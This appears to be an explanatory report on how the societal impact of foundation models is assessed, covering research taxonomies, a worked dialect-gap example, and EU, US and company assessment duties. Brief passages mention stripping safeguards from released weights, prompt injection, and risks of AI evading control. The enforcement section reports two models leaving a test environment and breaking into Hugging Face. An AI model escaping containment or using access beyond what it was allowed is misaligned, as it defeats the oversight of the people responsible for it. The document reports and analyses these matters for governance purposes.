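# Assessing the societal impact of foundation models and the evidence behind claimed harms

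## What foundation models and impact assessments are

A foundation model is an artificial-intelligence model trained on broad data that other people can adapt to many uses its developer did not specify. The most familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots, but there are also foundation models for images, speech and protein sequences. An impact assessment is a structured procedure for identifying, estimating and documenting the effects of a project to inform a decision about it. Officials have assessed dams, roads and pipelines this way for more than fifty years. Assessing foundation models is newer and much harder, mostly because of how people build and use them.

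### A model without a stated use

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a group of more than a hundred people connected to Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides how unfinished these models are, since somebody still has to build a product on top of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead use "general-purpose AI" in the *International AI Safety Report* for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

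Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns a task built from the raw data itself, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Developers then adapt the model, either by training it further on examples of one particular task (fine-tuning) or by giving it a written instruction (a prompt). OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, against 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2. It could take on a new task from a prompt describing it, though nobody had specifically trained it to do that or expected that it could. Bommasani and colleagues call this emergence, meaning that the behaviour arises from training without an engineer designing it. They pair it with homogenization, the tendency of very different applications to rest on the same few models. By 2021 almost all the leading language-processing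 systems were adaptations of a handful of base models, and any defect in a base model passed into everything developers made from it.

An assessor of a foundation model starts without a full list of what the model can do or where it will be used. Engineers assessing a dam know the river, the height of the wall and which villages lie in the valley. Software that screens job applications is less visible than a dam, but its assessor still knows roughly what to ask: do equally qualified applicants from different groups get through at the same rate, and can a rejected applicant appeal? The language model underneath that software may also be used to tutor schoolchildren, draft contracts and write fraudulent emails, in products whose makers have never spoken to the model's developer.

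Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is easier to reason about a specific system with specific users than about a model that could end up in many unforeseen systems. They divide the path to the public into five stages (creating data, curating it, training, adaptation and deployment) and say the direct social effect occurs in the last. A model that can produce abusive text might be tolerable if the company that builds the final product filters its output. For developers who control only the training stage, they propose surrogate measurements on a representative set of likely uses, which the developer would publish much as suppliers publish data sheets for metals and plastics. The analogy is imperfect because engineers know how steel's tensile strength affects whether a bridge stands, but nobody has a comparable formula for predicting a model's effect on a school system from its test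 score.

### Capability, risk, harm and societal impact

A *capability* is what a model can do under stated test conditions. For example, a chatbot might write a good phishing email, a message that poses as a bank or an employer to get the reader's password or money, when a tester asks for one. Nobody loses anything in the test. A *risk* is a possible harm with a likelihood and a severity. The tester could describe the risk by estimating how likely criminals are to use the chatbot this way and how much their victims would lose. *Harm* is damage that has happened to someone or something, as when a criminal sends the email and a pensioner transfers £2,000 in response. *Societal impact* is a change in people's lives or in institutions, good or bad, that a model helps to cause. For example, fraud losses might rise across a country, or banks might stop using email.

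People easily confuse one of these with the next. A headline that an AI system "can write scam emails" describes a capability, but many readers will take it for a harm. People make the same mistake with benefits. The skill that lets a chatbot write a convincing fake letter from a bank also lets it help a recent immigrant write to a real one, but this too is only a capability. Researchers would have to study separately whether immigrants get better treatment from their banks as a result.

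Fields also differ over what they mean by risk. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that discovers racial bias in its applicant-screening software. Policymakers and civil society may worry about individual rights and social equality, while the company may be more likely to see a threat to its reputation, and through that to public trust and sales. They could give the same finding quite different priority, so a statement of risk is incomplete unless it says who could be harmed.

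### The chain from capability to society

A model's ability affects society through a chain of five links: capability, access, use, outcome for a person, and aggregate effect on society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain (development, diffusion, use, initial harm, impact) and applies it to spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen individual or firm. In its example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate the messages and gets into an arms manufacturer's systems. The criminal sells the information found there to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die. The last step in that chain traces the consequences of a single incident, but a societal-impact assessment also has to add up the effects of many incidents, most of them less dramatic.

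At the first link, the assessor needs to know what a specific version of the model can do, with which tools and safeguards, and after how many attempts. A refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they have its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), and that users without the weights can often get around safeguards with carefully worded prompts.

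Access comes next, meaning who can use the model and on what terms. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts, but it mostly loses that control once it publishes the weights for download. Price also matters, as does whether the model works in the languages that fraudsters and their targets speak.

Use is harder to observe directly. An assessor can tell from access how many people could write phishing emails with the chatbot, but needs to know how many do, how often, and what they would have used otherwise, which criminals do not report.

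To assess the outcome, the assessor has to find out whether the email got through the filter, whether the recipient paid, and whether the bank returned the money. Much of this depends on factors other than the model. A firm that trains its staff, flags suspicious messages and gives only a few employees access to sensitive files will suffer less from the same email than a firm that does none of this. Bernardi and colleagues define initial harm as an event that would leave someone worse off "by default", because a later remedy can still make up the loss.

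The fifth and last link covers how many such outcomes there are, how many would have happened anyway, who bears them, and how institutions have changed in response. Evidence for this link is thin even for well-known abuses. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, which is evidence for the fourth link, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

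A finding at one link in the chain, whether of benefit or harm, does not carry over to the next. A chatbot may explain algebra well, and pupils may have it on their phones, but the class may still learn nothing because everyone uses it to copy out answers. The chain is also a simplification. Real cases involve a huge number of causal steps, and Bernardi and colleagues note that these could be sorted into such a scheme in several equally valid ways. Some effects arise outside the chain, before anyone uses the model, such as the electricity that training consumes and the working conditions of the people who prepare the data.

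### From environmental law to foundation models

The procedure comes from environmental law. According to the sourcebook of the Administrative Conference of the United States, the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach. The act requires federal agencies to attach a detailed statement to proposals for major actions that significantly affect the quality of the human environment. In the current US Code, this duty applies to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The act also affected private firms, because it covered any project that needed federal money or a federal permit.

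In such a statement, the analyst compares what would happen with the project and without it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, describe how an assessment of a water resource estimates the likely level of pollutants in each case. The level without the project is always hypothetical, which in their view makes impact assessment as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise. The project itself, however, has a definite site, design and owner.

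People still disagree about how far downstream the analysis must go. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in a dispute over a new 88-mile rail line in the Uinta Basin. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not analyse the effects of upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or space from the one under review, or that lie outside the agency's control. The ruling doesn't apply to software, but it illustrates a problem in assessing foundation models, because nearly everything that matters about them is downstream in this sense, in products that other companies build later.

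Algorithmic impact assessment applied the idea to government software. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed in the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that public agencies should assess any automated decision system before committing to it. The agency would publish the system's purpose, reach and timetable, check it for inaccuracy and bias, take public comments, and give outside researchers access once the system was running. It would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. They had in mind tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending or decide which school a child attends, and they wanted the assessment to cover both the code and the judges and police officers who enter data into such tools and interpret the results. Canada's government soon required its own agencies to complete a version of the assessment, a scored questionnaire of about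 sixty questions.

After this step, assessors no longer had a fixed site to study, and they often couldn't see clearly how the software worked, since vendors tend to treat it as a trade secret. They still knew how it would be used. For example, an agency that buys a tool for scoring defendants knows what the tool is for and whom it will score.

A foundation model has no fixed use when it is released, so a developer who tried to complete the AI Now disclosure that day would have to leave "purpose" and "reach" mostly blank. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that assessments made in advance draw on existing information, such as earlier use cases and measurements in test environments. For a new model with new abilities, earlier use cases may be a poor guide, so the assessor relies more on the tests. Researchers have since developed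 frameworks for this situation, and legislators and companies have written duties for it.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues only partly accept the assumption made so far, that impacts exist independently of the assessments that measure them. They describe an impact as a proxy for harm that institutions settle on because they can measure it and act on it. Environmental assessments, for example, record changes to water, air and soil, but don't measure the resulting harms, such as illness, inedible crops and a river that people no longer swim in. Metcalf and colleagues accept that impacts are real, but object that an assessment can meet every procedural requirement even when its proxy has become far removed from the harm.

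Their clearest example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the company worked on with a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants followed the established guidelines and listed impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, they noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. The assessment did not mention the refugee crisis, although some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh in a conflict in which critics accused Facebook of playing a key role. The case shows that an assessment can follow its method faithfully and miss the event that prompted it. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Metcalf and colleagues give no count. A developer that reports the share of phishing requests its chatbot refuses could have a similar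 problem, because that figure is real and can be checked but does not include the pensioner's £2,000.

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines how firms would carry out assessments. Assessments are meant to make builders think about consequences early and to leave a record that the public and later lawmakers can use. They suit cases where builders hold the relevant knowledge but have little incentive to produce the information, and the public has no other way to get it. This means the builders have to do the assessing, and Selbst expects their priorities to reshape it. Something similar happened with employment law, where research found that firms came to talk about diversity more than discrimination because diversity is easier to justify on business grounds. The 1969 act is not a model for forcing better outcomes either, because the Supreme Court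 came to treat it as purely procedural. Selbst concludes that assessments will improve design only in firms that already feel some social obligation, but still thinks they are worth requiring for the records they leave. Metcalf and colleagues put more weight on an outside body with the power to demand changes. Without one, they argue, a company ends up setting its own definition of an impact.

The central difficulty is that evidence is easiest to get about how a model behaves, while decisions depend on how it affects society. A developer can test a model in days, before release, under conditions it chooses. The model's effects on fraud, schooling or employment depend on uses that nobody has listed, by people the developer doesn't know. These effects emerge over years, alongside many other causes of the same changes, and regulators, companies and the public mostly have to make decisions before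 they emerge.

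## The categories and levels that research frameworks use

Nobody can list everything people will do with a foundation model, so researchers have tried to list the kinds of effect it might have. Such a list is called a taxonomy. Most frameworks also separate levels of study, because testing a model in a laboratory is very different from finding out how it affected a city's schools.

### The model and the society around it

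In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) separate what an evaluator can learn about a model without knowing its use from what depends on people and institutions. They began with two workshops for thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government. The experts named and grouped possible impacts in the first workshop and discussed which ones could feasibly be evaluated in the second. Researchers then spent a year collecting existing tests.

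The framework has seven categories for base-level evaluation, which covers both tests of the model and accounts of how its developer made it.

| Category | What an evaluator would measure or record | A limit the researchers admit |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Words, traits or images that the model associates with a group | Tests can flag a neutral fact as a stereotype, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population |
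| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hateful or threatening output, and how the model's values compare with those in international surveys | Automatic toxicity scorers flag harmless mentions of an identity and miss coded insults |
| Disparate performance | Accuracy for each language, accent or group separately | There are too many combinations of groups to test, and small groups supply little data |
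| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | Researchers disagree on what belongs in the total, and hardware makers and data centres disclose too little |
| Privacy and data protection | How much of its training data a tester can get the model to reproduce | Confirming a leak may require data that outsiders cannot see |
| Financial costs | The price of data, computing, storage and working hours | Computing is the easiest part to price, and hidden labour drops out |
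| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, breaks and psychological support for the people who label data and check outputs | Companies publish little, and insecure jobs can keep workers from documenting bad conditions |

Stereotypes and disparate performance are separate categories, though people often call both "bias". A model can describe two groups in equally respectful terms and still give one of them worse answers. Environmental impact, financial cost and labour conditions differ from the other categories because prompting the model doesn't reveal them, so an outsider needs the developer's electricity bills and contracts.

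Users also face financial costs, which tend to be higher in some languages. Companies that sell access to a model typically charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If the model's developer used little text in a language, the software tends to split that language into more tokens, so the same question costs more to ask.

For society-level evaluation, Solaiman and colleagues offer five categories:

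- *Trustworthiness and autonomy* covers trust in news and information, overreliance on a model's output, and personal privacy. One proposed method is to survey people in several countries repeatedly.
- *Inequality, marginalisation and violence* covers the erasure of communities, lasting exclusion, and abusive content such as sexual images made without consent.
- *Concentration of authority* covers surveillance and military use, and the spread of one culture's norms through a product that the whole world uses. Governments keep many of these uses secret, so the suggested measure is a crude count of deployments or devices sold.
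- *Labour and creativity* covers intellectual property and jobs. Evaluators can measure what people earn per minute with and without a model, and later look at wages and unemployment.
- *Ecosystem and environment* covers the gap between those who can afford to build models and those who can't, along with environmental damage through the whole supply chain.

Methods for evaluating societal effects are much less developed than those for the base level, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that there are few case studies to learn from. They connect every base-level category to at least one societal category, so an evaluator can see where to look next, but they offer no way to calculate a societal effect from a base-level score. They still think base-level tests are worth running, partly because some patterns would be unacceptable in any use. They define social impact mainly as harmful effects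 that evaluators can already measure, so they mention benefits only briefly.

### Adding the person who uses the model

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) add human interaction as a third layer, between capability and systemic impact. They borrow the reasoning from safety engineering. Inspecting each component separately can work for a tightly constrained industrial process, but it fails when people and software interact freely, because the combination may cause an accident.

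Their main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, the question is whether anyone believes them, which depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. The systemic layer covers effects such as a general loss of trust in the media, which also depends on whether a country has working fact-checkers. In the chain from capability to society, the human interaction layer covers both use and the outcome for a person, while access has no layer of its own.

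Each layer has its own methods and weaknesses. Capability evaluation relies on fixed sets of questions, human raters, and testers who try to make the model misbehave. Studies of human interaction always need human participants. A laboratory experiment can isolate a cause, but its results may not carry over to ordinary life. Observing people as they use a released product is more realistic but rarely isolates a cause. At the systemic layer, a small pilot can mislead because an advantage may disappear once everybody has the tool. Assessments made after release come too late to influence how the developer built the model. Forecasts can come earlier, but they need many assumptions. For example, a forecaster who estimates that a model can do half of a clerk's tasks must still make an assumption about whether the clerk will get more done or lose the job.

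Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for assessing capability to model developers, human interaction to the companies that build applications, and systemic impact to governments and other outside groups. None of these groups has to wait for the others. For example, an economist can study the effects of a comparable older technology while the developer is still training the model.

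### Individuals, society and the biosphere

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London collected 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, grouped the concerns into 14 categories, and marked whether each paper implied effects on individuals, society or the biosphere (ecosystems and the planet). The biospheric level includes concerns that testing a chatbot would never detect, such as mining for the metals in computer chips, water use for cooling data centres, and harm to animals. The same problem can appear at several levels, since a biased answer may insult the person who reads it and many such answers may entrench a prejudice across a society.

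Their map records how often researchers raise each concern. Bias and prejudice appear in about 43% of the papers, environmental effects in about 11%, and extreme or catastrophic risks in only two papers. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues conclude that governments have given speculative catastrophes too much attention compared with harms that are already happening. The counts support that conclusion only weakly, because they measure what academics chose to write about, in English and mostly before August 2023. The database search also used terms such as "large language model", so it could miss work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI in general. And researchers have less to document about a disaster that has not happened, however likely it is.

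### Working out which risks apply to a use

A company with one of these taxonomies still has to decide which entries matter for the product it is building. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) start from this problem in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. A model's tendency to invent facts is serious in a summary of a legal contract but may not matter at all to a novelist who wants ideas.

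They divide an AI system into six parts, each of which can create its own risks: the broad domain (such as hiring), the specific use, the context (who uses the system and where its output goes), the data, the model and the prompt. Different people know about different parts, so the team wrote three questionnaires. The project's owner completes one when defining the use, a data scientist completes another when choosing a model, and the third is used at the end to check that the model's licence permits the use. To write the questions, the team asked five AI risk researchers what conditions might give rise to a risk, and the researchers produced fourteen conditions for just five risks.

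In the worked example, a company wants a chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The owner reports that visitors will type their own questions and see the replies, and that some visitors may be malicious. Together these answers indicate a risk of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody words the input so that the model misbehaves. The data scientist then checks whether the model's developer screened the training data for hateful content. If the documentation doesn't mention screening, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output too, though they leave the final choice to the organisation. Developers usually disclose little about training data, so this rule could result in toxic output being flagged for almost every product.

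A flag only means that people should look further and judge whether the risk is relevant. The method does not set priorities. It also leaves out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, because these don't belong to any one part of the system. This makes it more useful to a company checking its own product than to a city that wants to know how the product will affect its residents.

### A tutor that answers worse in one dialect

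Suppose a school district buys a language-model assistant that helps pupils with math homework. It explains the solution correctly 90% of the time when pupils write in standard American English, but only 82% of the time when they ask the same questions in African American English.

These numbers are invented, but researchers have found related problems in real systems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. The reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English. They also steered conversations towards mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Because this defect is in one component used for training, we can't infer from it how much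 worse a finished tutor would be.

In Solaiman and colleagues' framework, the eight-point gap belongs under disparate performance. The evaluator reports the two scores separately because the average can hide the gap. If a tenth of the questions are in African American English, the overall score is still 89.2%. The comparison requires matched questions, and *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes one way to produce them, by having a language model rewrite standard questions in the dialect while keeping their meaning. The paper also compares explanations, since a model may correctly accept "He be working" as grammatical and then wrongly explain it as a relaxed form of standard English, which would be a failure in a tutor.

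Stereotyping would go under bias rather than accuracy, because a tutor could repeat stereotypes and still get every sum right. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared three models' use of the dialect with that of native speakers and found that the models replicated stereotypes about African Americans.

At the societal level, Solaiman and colleagues would place the tutor under inequality, and perhaps also under concentration of authority if it pushes pupils towards mainstream English. They advise repeating the performance test once someone has adapted the model for a high-risk task, though their examples come from finance, health care and elections. Following this advice would give an evaluator a good measurement of the gap and a category for its possible consequences, but little guidance on how the gap affects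 individual pupils. Some may already write to the assistant in standard English and so be less affected. Others may copy down a wrong explanation or give up.

Those questions fit into the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues describe. At the capability layer, the developer measures the gap. At the human interaction layer, the tutoring company watches pupils from both groups use the assistant and sees who rephrases, who gets stuck and who trusts a wrong answer. At the systemic layer, the district or an outside researcher pilots the assistant in some schools and compares results over a year.

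Their harm categories fit the case less well. The nearest entry is "unfair capability distribution", defined as performing worse for some groups "in a way that harms the worse-off group". The accuracy test can show that the model performs worse, but the later studies are needed to show harm. The entry is listed with hateful images under the broad heading of representation and toxicity, so a summary by broad heading would hide it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues put the same problem under "unreliable performance". Comparing category totals from different frameworks therefore requires checking what each category contains.

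The frameworks also handle mixed results poorly. Imagine that the pilot raises test scores by six points among pupils who write in standard English and by four points among those who write in African American English, compared with similar schools that don't have the assistant. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows by two points. Weidinger and colleagues allow for studies of who benefits at the systemic layer, but all of their headings are harms, so they have no heading for the four-point gain, only for the wider gap. The district needs both numbers to decide whether to keep the assistant.

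### Lists without rankings

A critic could say that the district now has a dozen headings but does not know which to investigate first, or what finding would settle any of them.

The complaint about ranking is mostly right. Solaiman and colleagues recommend giving every category equal importance. This guards against neglecting labour conditions just because toxic output is easier to test, but it doesn't help a district that can afford only one study decide what to study. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues doubt that anyone can weigh the harms precisely enough. It is hard to compare a slight but cumulative harm to the planet, which affects billions of people and is hard to perceive, with a more visible, severe harm to a few people that may not spread. The district still has to choose, and if nobody ranks the harms openly, evaluators will probably study whatever is cheapest to test.

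The critic is only partly right about the evidence. The base-level categories come with things to measure, and Weidinger and colleagues propose methods for every layer. They also mark which of their examples had actually happened by 2023. Of their 21 types of harm, 13 have at least one real example and eight have only hypothetical ones. A single real example proves that a harm can occur, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

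None of these frameworks sets a score at which a harm counts as established or a gap becomes intolerable. Weidinger and colleagues regard setting that threshold as a value judgement that should come from expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. They add that the threshold can differ between uses, since a false statement matters more in a news app than in a tool for writing fiction. That seems correct, but it means the district cannot determine from any taxonomy whether eight points is too many.

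The best argument for lists is that they prevent omissions and make gaps visible. Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and sorted them by harm, layer and type of output. They found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but only four evaluations of any kind for audio and none for video. Researchers had already documented dialect gaps in speech recognition, yet there was no tool for testing generative systems for the same problem, which would have mattered to a district about to buy a talking version of the tutor.

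In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used the seven base-level categories as a checklist for 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. They found the developers' reporting sparse. The researchers had rejected other taxonomies as too detailed to apply, too general, or limited to how a model behaves. They left out the societal categories because those effects depend on how people deploy a model.

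A checklist can only reveal gaps in the categories it lists, as the assessment of Facebook in Myanmar illustrates. A list that researchers compile from published papers will also tend to omit whatever those papers neglected.

Lists are probably most useful when their users must give a reason for each category they skip. The district might study pupils' results first and set energy use aside because it expects the tutor to add little to it. Parents could then see the district's priorities and object to them.

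## Assessment duties in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies have attached duties to some of the harms listed in research taxonomies, which are not themselves binding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two such duties, one for certain organisations that use AI systems (Article 27) and one for developers of the most advanced models (Article 55). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the largest developers. Many of these developers also have their own safety policies.

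The EU law distinguishes a model from an AI system built around it, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. A *provider* develops a model or a system and puts it on the market. A *deployer* uses a system in its own work.

| Regime | Who assesses what | When | Which harms | Main evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Some deployers assess their own use of a high-risk system | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Harm to the fundamental rights of the people affected | The deployer's account of its use, and information from the provider | The deployer notifies a national authority |
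| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers assess their most advanced models | Before release and afterwards, since 2 August 2025 | "Systemic" risks, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Model tests, risk modelling, monitoring | Under the Code, the provider proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| NIST framework, with the Berkeley profile | Any organisation may use the framework; the profile is mainly for model developers | At each major stage of development or deployment | A broad range, including discrimination and labour disruption | Tests, past incidents, outside feedback | A go/no-go decision |
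| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers assess their models; in Illinois, outside auditors examine the developers | California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 | The most severe risks | Mostly the developer's own tests | Publication, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits from 2028 |
| Company safety frameworks | Developers assess their own models | During development and before release | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Capability tests | A model that crosses a threshold gets more safeguards, or the company holds it back |

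### The deployer's assessment in Europe

Article 27 is the closest of these to the assessment that the AI Now Institute proposed for public agencies. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage of the act, gives education, health care and housing as examples of public services that private companies may provide. The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for listed uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. A town hall that ranks job applicants with AI software would have to assess the effect on their rights, but an ordinary private employer using the same software would not.

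*Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how anyone can complain. It must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

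Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to measure anything. The deployer describes the risks, taking into account the provider's information, and in similar cases may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The article sets no level of risk above which the deployer must not use the system, so, like the American environmental statute, it is purely procedural.

No deployer has to do any of this yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The two institutions attributed the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.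 The amendments also let a deployer copy in relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for some uses of personal data.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This category covers the most advanced models, and the European Commission can add others because of their capabilities, number of users or the tools they can operate. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

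The act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Bengio and colleagues instead use the phrase for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which they separate from malicious use and malfunctions.

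The same risk can be systemic under one of these definitions but not the other. The risk that a terrorist will build a biological weapon with a model's help is systemic under the act, but Bengio and colleagues place it under malicious use. They would count falling wages among translators as a systemic effect. Under the act, somebody would first have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, which is difficult when less advanced models also translate well.

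### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is short and leaves most of the method open. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supply the detail. Providers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance either. Before a signatory releases a model, it works through four steps:

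1. *Identify the risks.* Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for further risks, using a wider list that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies.
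2. *Analyse each risk.* The provider tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as incident records, forecasts, expert interviews or surveys of affected people. It then models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of numbers or simply a word such as "moderate".
3. *Decide whether the risks are acceptable.* The provider compares its findings with tiers that it has defined mainly by what a model can do. It adds a safety margin, since tests can understate a model's abilities and people may get around its safeguards.
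4. *Proceed or hold back.* If the risks are not acceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This procedure is much fuller than the one in Article 27, and it ends in a decision about the product. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects it to improve safety meaningfully if providers adopt it widely. But each provider writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about similar models without either breaking the Code.

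A provider can also easily drop risks on the wider list at the first step. The list doesn't mention jobs, and its nearest heading is "economic security". It does mention non-discrimination, but a provider need only carry a risk forward if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models discriminate too. A provider could use that reasoning to drop the tutor's eight-point dialect gap before anyone had analysed it.

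The provider explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must give reasons why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The report is normally due by the day of release, and the provider doesn't have to wait for approval.

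After a model's release, the Code relies more on actual incidents. Providers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. They have fifteen days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. These reports could supply some of the systematic evidence of harm that is now missing, though the pensioner's £2,000 loss would probably be too small to appear in them.

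The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases.

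It is less certain whether the Commission can find problems for itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

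### American guidance and state laws

NIST's framework has four functions: setting policies and responsibilities (*Govern*), identifying uses and their possible effects (*Map*), testing the system (*Measure*), and deciding what to do about the risks (*Manage*). Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the framework to foundation models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They advise developers to set limits on acceptable risk and to update the most important steps at each go/no-go decision, such as whether to invest heavily in training or to deploy a model.

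The profile covers a wider range of societal risks than the four that are compulsory under the Code. It includes bias that appears in many products at once because they share a model, damage to trust and democratic processes, and disruption of labour markets. It also recommends that developers track important risks that nobody can measure yet. NIST's framework calls for estimates of beneficial as well as harmful impacts, which neither EU duty requires, but organisations can ignore the entire framework without penalty.

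The state laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A large developer must publish a safety framework, summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law does not set the level of risk at which the developer must stop.

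California's governor asked a group of experts for advice before the legislature passed SB 53. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more public information, outside evaluation and reports of harm after release. The experts explicitly left out effects on labour and the environmental effects of large data centres, which they considered subjects for further work.

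New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits would make it harder for a company to misreport its own tests. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework cannot tell the public whether that framework was strict enough.

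### Thresholds in company policy

Companies were already writing frontier safety frameworks before these laws required them. These frameworks are plans for managing severe risks as a company's models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template that draws mainly on the EU Code, so the legal and voluntary versions are becoming more alike.

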